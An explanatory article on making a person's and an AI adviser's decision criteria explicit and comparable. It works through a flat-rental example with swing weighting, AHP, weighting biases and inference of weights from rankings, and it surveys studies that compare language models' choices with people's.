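# Aligning human and AI decision criteria

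## What it means for a person and an AI system to share decision criteria

People increasingly use advice from AI systems to make decisions, such as which flat to rent or which bank customer to investigate. The person and the system each judge the options by decision criteria, the respects in which one option counts as better or worse than another. Aligning the two sets of criteria means making them explicit, comparing them and addressing the differences. This is narrower than AI alignment in general, which concerns whether AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It deals with a particular decision, the person accountable for it and the system that advises on it.

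A system that recommends what the person would have chosen anyway may still not be well aligned, as a small worked example shows.

### Four flats and two sets of weights

The vocabulary comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people choose when their aims conflict. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for civil servants, presents its standard form, which applies to private choices with little change.

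For example, a person who has to rent a flat is choosing between four. The flats are the alternatives, and the person is the decision maker, who is responsible for the choice. They judge the flats by three criteria: monthly rent in euros, commute in minutes and floor area in square metres. Euros can't be added to minutes, so each criterion needs a value function, which converts the measurement into a score between 0 and 1. A rent of 1,600 euros scores 0 and a rent of 800 euros scores 1. The commute score rises from 0 at 60 minutes to 1 at 10 minutes, and the area score rises from 0 at 30 square metres to 1 at 80. All three functions are straight lines, so a rent of 1,200 euros, halfway along the scale, scores 0.5.

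Real value functions are often curved, though linear ones keep the arithmetic simple. In the handbook's example, an emergency call service gains 50 points out of 100 when its capacity rises from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200. A tenant may well value extra square metres less as the flat gets larger.

Then come the weights. The weight of a criterion is how much a move from its worst to its best level adds to an alternative's total score, and the weights sum to 1. The person gives rent 0.5, commute 0.3 and area 0.2. A weight belongs to the range as much as to the criterion: on a scale that ran only from 1,000 to 1,050 euros, rent would deserve very little, however tight the person's budget. The additive score of a flat is the sum, over all criteria, of weight times value. For flat D, which costs 1,000 euros, lies 35 minutes from work and has 60 square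 metres, the person's score is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.645.

An AI system also advises on the choice. It uses the same three criteria and value functions, but its weights are 0.4 for rent, 0.2 for commute and 0.4 for area. The table gives each flat's raw figures, with the value in brackets, and both totals to two decimals.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Area | Person's score | AI system's score |
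|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 € (0.875) | 50 min (0.2) | 40 m² (0.2) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| B | 1,200 € (0.5) | 20 min (0.8) | 50 m² (0.4) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| C | 1,500 € (0.125) | 15 min (0.9) | 75 m² (0.9) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| D | 1,000 € (0.75) | 35 min (0.5) | 60 m² (0.6) | 0.65 | 0.64 |

No flat beats another on all three criteria, so the weights matter. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because 0 marks the bottom of a chosen scale rather than the absence of worth. The first column of totals therefore doesn't show that D is a fifth better than A. The Government Analysis Function would object to including rent as a criterion, because it tells civil servants to assess costs separately and set them against the benefits at the end, so that the result fits the rules for public spending, which don't apply to a tenant.

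### Agreement on the flat

Both judges put D first. Now suppose that D goes to another tenant that afternoon. The person takes B, and the system recommends C.

C's rent is 300 euros higher than B's, but C is 25 square metres larger and five minutes closer to work. With the person's weights, the higher rent lowers C's score by 0.19 relative to B's, while the extra space and shorter commute raise it by 0.13, so B wins. With the system's weights, the rent lowers C's score by 0.15 and the other two criteria raise it by 0.22, so C wins. Both sets of weights are the same as when the person and the system agreed on D. They already differed then, but D was good enough on every criterion to hide the difference.

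Outcome agreement means that the person and the AI system choose or rank the alternatives alike. Criteria alignment also requires them to judge by the same criteria, measured and weighted alike. Outcome agreement can be weak evidence of criteria alignment, and how weak depends on the alternatives. With these four flats, a judge who splits the remaining weight equally between commute and area will choose D with any weight on rent from 0.36 to 0.73. Someone who cares about rent far more than anything else would therefore make the same choice as someone who barely puts it first.

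The same thing happens outside toy examples. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 large language models choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. They assumed an additive rule much like the one above, with one weight on quality and one on price. They introduced some questions with a sentence that framed the purchase as a treat, and others with one that framed it as routine. Theory and earlier experiments hold that the treat framing makes people weigh quality more and price less, and so choose the premium version more often. Every model did so, on average more than twice as often. But among the ten models whose weights the study could estimate, both weights moved as the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing. Both moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one did in the rest. The study did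 not ask people the same questions, so its evidence for a gap between people and models depends on the theory being right.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares two human samples with five models. Both people and models rated a physician who kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models came close to the human ranking of the physician's moral character, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 in one of the two samples, though over only four averages. But they attributed different motives to the physician. People did not see a physician who reported the fraud as any keener to help others than one who kept silent, while all five models did, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. Hostile motives also counted against the physician in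 people's ratings of character, and counted significantly less in four of the five models. This is the study's closest result to a difference in weights, but it comes from ratings rather than choices, and from models such as GPT-4o that have since had several successors.

Language models that stand in for survey respondents show a related gap. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between profiles that vary in several attributes at once, so that researchers can see how people trade one attribute off against another. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports that models match people fairly well on each attribute taken alone, but do not consistently match the way people combine attributes. For example, a model can get the average preference for skilled candidates right and still miss how skill trades off against country of origin. In *Right Advice,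 Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between "decision alignment" and "reason alignment" in everyday moral advice.

### Ways for criteria to differ

In the flat example, the person and the system differ only in their weights, which is the easy case. A person and a system can give criteria the same weights and still differ in other ways.

One side may lack a criterion that the other uses. If we remove the commute from the person's weights and rescale the other two to sum to 1, D still comes first at 0.71, but A is now second at 0.68 and B drops to 0.47. A system without the commute criterion would again agree with the person on D, but its second choice would be A, which is 50 minutes from work. An AI system can also respond to something that the person would never accept as a reason. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared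 17 language models with 30 people on choices between pairs of products. The order of the products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points. Across order, price, ratings and nudges, the largest shifts in the models' choices exceeded 90 points.

Two judges may also share a criterion in name and measure it by different proxies, a proxy being a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody cares about. Civil servants may use the distance to the nearest trunk road as a proxy for good road connections. The flat hunter thinks of the commute as minutes from door to door, and a listings site might compute it as straight-line distance to the city centre. Both would report that they weigh the commute at 0.3, and they would mean different things by it. (Value functions of different shape do similar damage: the same minutes, scored differently.)

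Whether people's stated priorities appear to match what they reward can depend on how the attributes are measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who call an attribute of AI answers important also give higher ratings to answers that have it. The study found no link (a coefficient of 0.00) when it used proxies taken from the text of the answers, but a clear one (0.85) when it used other participants' perceptions of how strong each model was on that attribute. A third measure gave a result in between, which the data could not reliably distinguish from either of the others.

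Most studies look for differences in weight. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices among hotel rooms to infer how much extra they would pay for a harbour view or a higher floor. People in an earlier study valued each additional floor at about 22 Hong Kong dollars. The figures for all the models were well below that, and the models generally put less weight on the view as well. The paper describes these gaps without treating them as errors, which seems right, because nothing in a choice of hotel room makes the human figure the correct one. The gaps matter only because a guest who follows a model's advice should know about them.

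In the shopping experiment, part of the gap between 9.4 percentage points (the effect of price on people's choices) and 90 may reflect consistency, meaning how closely a judge's decisions follow one fixed rule, rather than how much price matters. A judge who always applies the same weights will switch completely when a price crosses the critical point, while a judge who has those weights but applies them inconsistently will switch only some of the time.

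Finally, judges may combine the same criteria by different rules. The additive score is compensatory, so enough space can make up for a long commute, but many people do not decide that way. If the flat hunter rejects everything more than 30 minutes from work, A and D are eliminated before scoring, and B wins. An AI system with exactly the person's weights but no such cut-off would still recommend D. Decision analysts have separate methods, called outranking methods, for cases where a strength on one criterion cannot make up for a weakness on another. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (Brumar, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) treats picking the best option as a different task from accepting whatever passes a threshold, as a tenant does when taking the first flat that meets every requirement.

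The same group of people may use both if-then rules and priority weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people how they had just decided which patients should receive a donated kidney. Most rated if-then statements and priority weights highest among five strategies. Those who favoured weights could say which features counted for more, but could not give exact numbers.

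Even when no criterion has a cut-off, adding up scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. Decision analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence. A person who could work from home if they had room for a desk will mind a long commute less in a large flat, so how much they would pay for a shorter commute depends on the flat's size. As a practical test, the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to stop when someone answers a question about trade-offs with "it depends" and find out what it depends on.

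### Where the criteria sit in an AI system

Finding out which of these differences is present is a different job for different kinds of AI system.

An explicit scoring formula, like the one in the flat example, has its criteria and weights written into the program. ValueCharts and LineUp, two well-known visualization tools, display alternatives across several attributes and let the user change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Anyone can read the criteria in such a formula, but it doesn't show whether there were good grounds for the weights.

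A trained predictor learns from past cases, such as records of which flats earlier tenants took. Its developers choose the data, the labels and the measure of error, and the training procedure sets the model's parameters. Most such models don't store the weight of the commute as a single number. Its influence is spread across many parameters and may vary from flat to flat. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2026), in *DARE*, a proposal for a decision-support framework, observe that this leaves people little say beyond building the dataset. In Podium, a halfway case, the user ranks some of the alternatives and a learning algorithm uses that ranking to infer weights that a person can inspect.

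A language-model adviser will list its criteria when asked, with weights if the user wants them. Whether that list describes what produced the recommendation is an open question in each case, and Wu and Dreher warn that generated rationales need not reflect the information that shaped the output. A chatbot does produce a justification and will change it when questioned, so Chatzimparmpas and Dimara describe its behaviour too strongly when they hold that such models cannot expose, justify or revise their reasoning at all. It is still doubtful, however, whether the justification is connected to the recommendation.

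One way to avoid this doubt is to ignore the reasons a model gives and observe its choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit covering more than 61,000 sets of hotels, measured each attribute's importance both by how often the models' reasons mentioned it and by how much it changed their recommendations. The effect on recommendations was stable across nine wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 percentage points for any attribute. This seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose models chose the premium version much less often when a single added sentence framed the purchase as routine. The two findings are compatible if the weights a model gives to attributes stay the same when the request is reworded but change when a different buyer is described. In that case, a statement such as "this model gives price a weight of 0.4"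 is incomplete unless it includes the information the model had about the buyer.

### How three fields came to the problem

Decision analysis is a prescriptive field that uses criteria to work out what people should choose to be consistent with their stated preferences. Its practitioners meet with stakeholders, draw out their value functions and weights, and compute the scores. When judges disagreed, the disagreement was between human colleagues.

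*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces psychologists' efforts to describe how people judge, well or badly, to a 1955 paper by Hammond, an American psychologist who treated the clinician as an instrument to study. He borrowed the lens model from research on perception. In this model, a judge estimates something hidden from several visible cues, none of them fully reliable. Ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their answers to an inkblot test. Hammond fitted a weighted sum of cues to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients. The sums predicted the same clinicians' estimates for the other half with a median correlation of 0.85.

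A second study in the 1955 paper bears more directly on AI advice. A medic and a psychologist judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. No objective outcome was available to show who was right, but Hammond could still compare the two judges by comparing the models fitted to their judgments. The same method works if one of the judges is an AI system. Hammond went on to study pairs of people who had to reach a joint judgment. He and a co-author later used the term "false agreement" for what happens with flat D, where two parties agree in practice while disagreeing in principle. They called the reverse "false disagreement", in which both parties hold the same policy but apply it so inconsistently that their answers differ. Late in life Hammond regretted relying so heavily on weighted sums, since the lens model doesn't require them.

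Visualization researchers were the last to take up the problem. They built interfaces for comparing, ranking and weighting alternatives, mostly using the additive score. A review that Chatzimparmpas and Dimara cite found AI methods in only 5 of 88 such systems. The researchers repeatedly found that users often had no criteria ready to enter. As Brumar and colleagues point out, the formal methods depend on somebody specifying the criteria and the functions that evaluate them, and for some problems specifying these is the hard part.

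### Decisions whose criteria are still forming

The flat example above is a well-defined decision because the alternatives, criteria and weights are all set before the person starts choosing. In an ill-defined decision, the person is still working out the goals, criteria or alternatives while deciding. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara distinguish being ill-defined from being uncertain. A gambler who knows the stakes and the odds faces a well-defined decision, even though the outcome is unknown. A bank analyst looking for money laundering faces an ill-defined one, because what counts as suspicious changes as criminals adapt and auditors reinterpret old cases.

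Cibulski and Bruckner (2025), in *Towards Understanding Decision Problems as a Goal of Visualization Design*, use "ill-defined" more broadly. They consider most decisions ill-defined because no formal definition of correctness exists, so no option is provably the best. By that standard, even the tidy version of the flat example is ill-defined, since nothing outside the person makes 0.5 the right weight for rent. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing criteria because it covers only the cases in which there is not yet a settled set to compare.

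Cibulski and Bruckner also offer 15 questions for characterizing a decision, each with an easier and a harder end. They include whether the alternatives are known or turn up along the way, whether the decision maker can specify what is important or only describe it vaguely, and how severe the consequences are. A real search for a home lands near the harder end on several of them, because new listings appear every day, the consequences last for years, and most people search too rarely to be practised at it. Cibulski and Bruckner hold that people construct preferences while deciding and do not simply look them up. Their example is a car buyer who discovers that better warranties exist and raises the budget to get one.

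If they are right, a person's criteria cannot serve as a fixed standard for checking the AI system. Suppose the flat hunter visits B and finds that the bedroom faces a tram line. Quiet becomes a fourth criterion, but the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already sum to 1 and leave no weight for it, so they no longer describe how this person judges flats. Comparing the AI system with the previous day's weights would measure its distance from criteria that the person has already given up.

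## Asking a person for criteria and weights

The most direct way to learn how somebody judges flats is to ask them. Decision analysts use the term preference elicitation for any procedure that draws out a person's criteria, value functions or weights. Asking produces stated weights, as opposed to weights an analyst infers from the person's choices. Asking is hard to do well because people forget things that matter to them, and the numbers they give depend partly on how the analyst asks.

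### From objectives to measurable criteria

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) describes four steps for eliciting criteria and weights. The decision maker lists objectives, chooses a measure for each, sets the value functions and only then assigns weights.

People's first lists of objectives tend to be too short. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt review experiments in which people overlooked important objectives, often because only the most salient ones came to mind. In one experiment, people listed more objectives after researchers gave them generic categories and challenged them to add more. An analyst can also ask the flat hunter to write a wish list, describe a terrible flat, or consider the view of whoever will share the place. An overly long list does little harm at this stage, since the person can later give an objective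 a weight of zero.

Each objective then needs a measure, preferably in natural units. For example, "good location" can be measured in minutes of door-to-door travel. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found a gap between stated priorities and the concrete features of AI answers, which shows why the measure matters. In the same data, from 1,396 people and 29,347 rated answers, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. However, the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well.

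Next, the analyst removes double counting. Suppose the flat hunter also lists "near a metro station". If the station matters only because it shortens the commute, scoring both would penalise a remote flat twice for its long commute. The analyst can ask whether the person would still care about the station if the commute stayed the same. If not, the analyst takes it off the list.

Finally, the analyst sets the range of each criterion. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the available alternatives, and a global scale runs from the worst to the best level that the person considers plausible. The flat example uses global scales, which extend beyond the four available flats, so the analyst could add a new listing at 850 euros without starting again.

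### Swing weighting

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary flat with the worst level on every criterion: a rent of 1,600 euros, a 60-minute commute and 30 square metres. The analyst asks which criterion the person would most like to move, or "swing", from its worst level to its best. The person picks rent, so the drop from 1,600 to 800 euros gets 100 points. Cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10 gets 60 points because it is worth 60% as much to the person as the drop in rent. Going from 30 to 80 square metres gets 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size.

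These points also imply prices. If 100 points correspond to 800 euros, the 60 points for the commute correspond to 480 euros, or 9.60 euros a month for each of the 50 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a square metre is worth 6.40 euros. Each figure is a trade-off rate, which is how much of one criterion a judge gives up for one unit of another. The analyst can check the points by asking whether the person would really pay 96 euros more a month to save ten minutes each way. If not, the points need revising. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most decision analysts work like this, using a simple method such as swing weighting and testing the result with a few trade-off questions.

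An analyst can also begin with the trade-offs. Suppose one flat costs 1,600 euros and is ten minutes from work. The analyst asks what price would make a flat of the same size, 60 minutes from work, just as good. Somebody with the weights above would answer 1,120 euros.

### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, a person compares criteria two at a time. Each answer is a ratio on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) proposes AHP for policy makers who must balance profit against two measures of fairness in a model that approves loans. The weights derived from the policy maker's comparisons then determine the model's approval thresholds.

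Suppose the flat hunter rates rent twice as important as commute and three times as important as area, and commute twice as important as area. These ratings fill a matrix.

| | Rent | Commute | Area | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Commute | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Area | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.16 |

The weights are the eigenvector for the matrix's largest eigenvalue, scaled to sum to 1. With three criteria, you can get the same result by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of the three. The four flats keep the order they had with the swing weights, although A comes within 0.01 of B.

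The answers don't quite fit together. If rent counts twice as much as commute, and commute twice as much as area, rent should count four times as much as area, but the person said three. The consistency ratio measures such mismatches. For *n* criteria with perfectly consistent answers, the largest eigenvalue λ equals *n*, and any inconsistency pushes it higher. The consistency index is

(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1),

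and the consistency ratio divides this index by its average for matrices filled at random. Here λ is 3.009 and the index 0.005. The random average for three criteria is a little over 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues put the usual limit at 0.1, beyond which the person should rate again. The flat hunter would exceed it by calling area twice as important as commute while leaving the other two answers unchanged. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another.

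Swing weighting suits measurable criteria with known ranges, and its weights have exactly the meaning that an additive score requires. AHP is useful when a criterion has no natural unit, such as the character of a neighbourhood, or when people find it easier to compare two things than to allot points. The analyst can also use its extra questions to catch mistakes. But ten criteria need 45 comparisons unless the analyst groups them, and a person can't rate one criterion as more than 9 times as important as another. This limit means that no weight can exceed 0.82 with three criteria, or 0.50 with ten.

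A more serious problem is that AHP comparisons usually leave out the ranges, as Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* "Is rent more important than commute?" has no definite answer without specifying how much rent and how many minutes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having policy makers compare fixed amounts, such as 100 dollars of profit per applicant against 0.1 on a fairness measure. They had not yet tested their procedure with users.

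### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the flat hunter now looks only at flats between 1,000 and 1,200 euros. The rent swing covers 200 euros instead of 800, so rent should get 25 points, while the other two criteria keep their 60 and 40. The correct weights become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. Somebody who keeps the old weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has, without noticing, cut the value of a minute's less commuting from 9.60 euros to 2.40. They would refuse to pay 200 euros more for a flat 25 minutes closer to work, although by their earlier answers those minutes were worth 240 euros.

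von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. The error was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 if a person makes no adjustment and 1 if the adjustment is complete. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their mean result as 0.34, although his text puts the typical adjustment at half. With an index of 0.34, the flat hunter would lower the weight of rent from 0.5 to 0.43 when it should fall to 0.2.

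The method of asking makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Swing weighting would therefore bring the weight of rent down to about 0.35, which is still far too high. Other results vary. Monat describes one experiment in which graduate students judging apartments adjusted their weights to the range of rents, and a series in which five of six experiments found no adjustment.

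Monat concludes that analysts should give up swing weighting, use fixed, wide global scales and ask plainly how important each criterion is. In his example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares three cars priced at 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. On a local scale, the cheapest car ranks first even though it is worst or tied for worst on every other criterion. It still narrowly ranks first after an adjustment of the size Fischer found for swing weighting. Monat's method did better than swing weighting on local scales in two of his three experiments and equally well in the other. His case is strongest for choices in which the alternatives barely differ on a heavily weighted criterion, because range errors distort the ranking most there.

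The flat example follows half of Monat's advice, since it combines wide fixed ranges with swings over those ranges. Monat suspects that this combination corrects for the range twice. That seems mistaken, because the person judges each swing over the same range that the value function uses, so the range enters the calculation only once.

An analyst can expose the error by eliciting the weights twice with different ranges and converting both sets into trade-off rates, such as the price of a minute. These rates should match. Comparing the weights themselves would not reveal the error, because they should change with the ranges. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* similarly points out that if the weights stay constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales, including in AHP.

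### Weights that change when a criterion is split

The flat hunter could replace floor area with two criteria, living space and bedroom space. The flats haven't changed, so the two new weights should add up to the old 0.2. In practice, the flat hunter might give each 0.15. If each flat scores the same on both new criteria as it did on floor area, and the weights on rent and commute shrink in proportion, flat C overtakes B as the second choice.

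Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. Under several weighting techniques, people gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were broken down in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller for techniques that derived the weights from overall judgments. The researchers suggest that spelling out an objective makes it more salient.

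These results describe groups, and an individual may behave differently. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, showed that averages over many people tend towards equal weights whatever each person does, so a group average can't establish that any one person is biased. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a criterion could raise or lower its weight. It attributes this partly to people whose numbers reflect how they rank the criteria more than how strong their preferences are.

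Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 environmental and energy cases. In nearly all of them, people had first weighted the main objectives and then divided each weight among that objective's parts. The number of parts still seemed to matter, but in a different way, as a part tended to get less weight when its objective had many parts. They found no evidence that people simply give everything the same weight, which earlier writers had proposed as a common error.

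Because the direction of the error is uncertain, each person needs a separate check. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, had each of a group of electric utility employees weight the attributes twice, once with all of them side by side and once through a hierarchy. The flat hunter can make a similar check by weighting area once as a whole and once in parts, then comparing the totals. Warning people in advance is not enough. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training on local residents and students in a real case of lake regulation, and Marttunen and colleagues list their study among those in which the error persisted.

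### Whether there are weights to find

When two methods give the same person different weights, there may be no answer to which set is right. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, and he asks in what sense such preferences exist at all. He draws on experiments in which ways of asking that should have been equivalent produced systematically different responses, and sometimes reversed which option people preferred. The way of asking shouldn't matter if people already had fully formed preferences.

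Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision and then returned to their starting point, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Weights that an analyst collects in the middle of a decision may therefore describe that decision and little else.

Many decision analysts accept that people construct their preferences during elicitation, and try to help them do it well. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares elicitation to architecture rather than archaeology. If people build their preferences during the interview, they can build them well or badly, so the profession needs a "building code". Montibeller and von Winterfeldt likewise report that analysts treat weighting as a constructive process. A careful procedure shows the person the full list of criteria and their ranges,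 points out the trade-offs that their weights imply, and lets them revise. The person can then defend the resulting weights to others.

This reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but it means that two careful procedures can produce different weights, and there may be no further fact about the person that settles which is correct. A comparison with an AI system has to allow for that variation. The flat hunter gave rent a weight of 0.5 in one procedure and 0.54 in the other, so a weight of 0.52 in an AI system would not be a sign of disagreement. The AI adviser's weight of 0.4 for area does suggest disagreement, because it is well above the 0.2 and 0.16 that the person gave.

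### Language models in the interview

Few people have a decision analyst to help them choose a flat, and researchers have begun to give language models part of the analyst's job. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people often recognise what they want only when they see it. Their criteria change as they compare options, an effect known as criteria drift.

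They propose seven design goals. First, the AI system should provoke reactions and leave the judgments to the person. A tool should show people concrete options early, vary those options systematically so that people notice new dimensions, and include edge cases likely to reveal where their reactions differ from their stated criteria. People should be able to revise everything, including how they framed the decision. The tool should also record how the criteria developed and, in groups, protect individuals from pressure to conform. For the flat hunter, an edge case might be a cheap, spacious flat near work with a tram line under the bedroom window. Considering it could have led the flat hunter to add quiet to the list before visiting B.

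In the tool InDecision, the user describes a decision in free text, and a language model generates eight options. The user narrows these to three. The model then proposes up to six criteria that might explain the selection, and the user adds, deletes and ranks criteria. The model offers narrower definitions for each remaining criterion. For example, "research acumen" in a candidate for graduate school might mean published work, research communication or experimental design. The cycle repeats with eight new options until the user is confident in the list of criteria.

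Castañeda and colleagues developed the tool with 11 people, who each brought an important decision of their own. Participants thought of new criteria while looking at options but had forgotten most of them by the time the tool let them edit the list. Some found importance ratings too limiting because their criteria depended on one another. Several who had seen only two choices discovered others in between. Some were unsure whether they were answering for their own benefit or to inform the model. These early impressions, gathered without a comparison group, don't show that the tool leads to better criteria. InDecision also produces an order of priority without ranges, so anyone who needs weights would still have to go through the swings.

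Later systems rely more on the model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model list short reasons why different people might choose each of two options. The reasons must be general enough to apply to other pairs. Such a list could remind the flat hunter of objectives they hadn't thought of. *CritLens* (2026) has the model draft the whole structure. From a sentence such as "select all-in-one printers for a remote work team", the model generates four to six main criteria, each with two to four measurable parts, and must justify that they don't overlap. The model then makes the AHP comparisons itself, and the system checks that the consistency ratio is below 0.1. A person reviews the result, partly because language models are known to favour options because of their position or length.

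A draft saves effort but may shape the answer. People who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to avoid such anchors. If the flat hunter starts with a model's weights and changes them slightly, the result will look like agreement between person and system, even though much of it came from the system.

Even a conversation without numbers may affect a person's priorities or choices. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tests whether the difficulty of the elicitation dialogue influences the choice that follows. Some participants answer simple yes-or-no questions about their tastes, while others must remember and calculate. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked for up to ten minutes with a chatbot that presented both sides of a dilemma and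 left the choice to them, and their priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal concerns. It is therefore safer to collect the person's own criteria and weights first, then introduce the model's suggestions in a second round and record the two rounds separately.

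## Inferring a person's weights from choices and rankings

Someone who can't say how many points a shorter commute should get may still be sure that they prefer flat B to flat A. Analysts can work backwards from such judgments to the weights that would produce them, a method called disaggregation. Because the person never has to put a number on importance, these inferred weights avoid the errors people make when they state such numbers, but inferring them introduces other errors.

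### Working backwards from a ranking

*Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos, 1982) introduced the classic procedure, UTA. The person ranks a few alternatives they know well, and a computer searches for an additive score that puts them in the same order. The search uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution when every condition is a weighted sum.

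*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski, 2005) describes how the UTA method infers weights from a ranking. UTA divides each criterion's scale into equal segments and estimates the value at each boundary, so it can find value functions that bend at those boundaries as well as weights. Each ranked alternative also gets an error term, the amount its score would have to shift to fit the ranking. UTA minimizes the sum of these errors. If the sum is zero, at least one additive score reproduces the ranking exactly.

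Suppose the flat hunter ranks D first, then B, A and C. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the straight-line value functions from before and write *r*, *c* and *a* for the weights of rent, commute and area. Each neighbouring pair in the ranking gives one condition:

D over B: 0.25*r* − 0.3*c* + 0.2*a* > 0

B over A: −0.375*r* + 0.6*c* + 0.2*a* > 0

A over C: 0.75*r* − 0.7*c* − 0.7*a* > 0

The numbers are differences between the flats' values. On rent, for example, D scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5, hence 0.25. Because the weights sum to 1, *c* + *a* equals 1 − *r*, and the third condition becomes 0.75*r* > 0.7(1 − *r*). So *r* must exceed 0.48. Preferring A to C is enough on its own to rule out the AI system's rent weight of 0.4. All three conditions together leave these ranges:

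| | Person's stated weight | Range that fits the ranking | AI system's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.4 |
| Commute | 0.3 | 0.19 to 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Area | 0.2 | 0 to 0.32 | 0.4 |

The six pairwise judgments, three of which follow from the others, let us estimate the flat hunter's weight on rent quite well. They hardly constrain the weight on area, so the flat hunter might not care about space at all.

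These ranges depend heavily on the assumption that value functions are straight lines. A tenant who mainly needs to get out of a 30-square-metre flat might score 40 square metres at 0.6, and 50, 60 and 75 at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.97. With that value function for area, the AI system's weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also produce the order D, B, A, C. The difference in weights that seemed proven could therefore be a difference in how the two judges value extra space. To rule this out, an analyst has to ask about the value function separately.

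### Keeping every compatible set of weights

When many sets of weights fit, an analyst can choose one with a tie-breaking rule. A reasonable rule is to make the smallest gap in score between flats next to each other in the ranking as large as possible, which here gives 0.515 for rent, 0.358 for commute and 0.127 for area. But the flat hunter has said nothing that favours these weights over 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

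Greco and colleagues object to that arbitrariness, and their method, now called robust ordinal regression, keeps every compatible value function. For each pair of alternatives *x* and *y*, the program finds the smallest and largest possible differences between their scores. If even the smallest difference is at least zero, *x* is at least as good as *y* under every compatible function, and the pair enters what they call the strong ranking. If only the largest difference is at least zero, it is possible but not certain that *x* is at least as good as *y*, and the pair enters the weak ranking. Later work such as *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls the strong relation "necessary".

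Before the person answers any questions, the strong ranking contains only the pairs in which one alternative is at least as good as the other on every criterion, and there are no such pairs among the four flats. Each new answer can add pairs. If the value functions are straight lines, preferring A to C also implies that D beats C, but it doesn't determine the order of D and B. The full method allows any rising value function, and in that case the same answer doesn't determine the order of D and C either. The analyst shows the strong ranking to the person, who can add to it or reject part of it.

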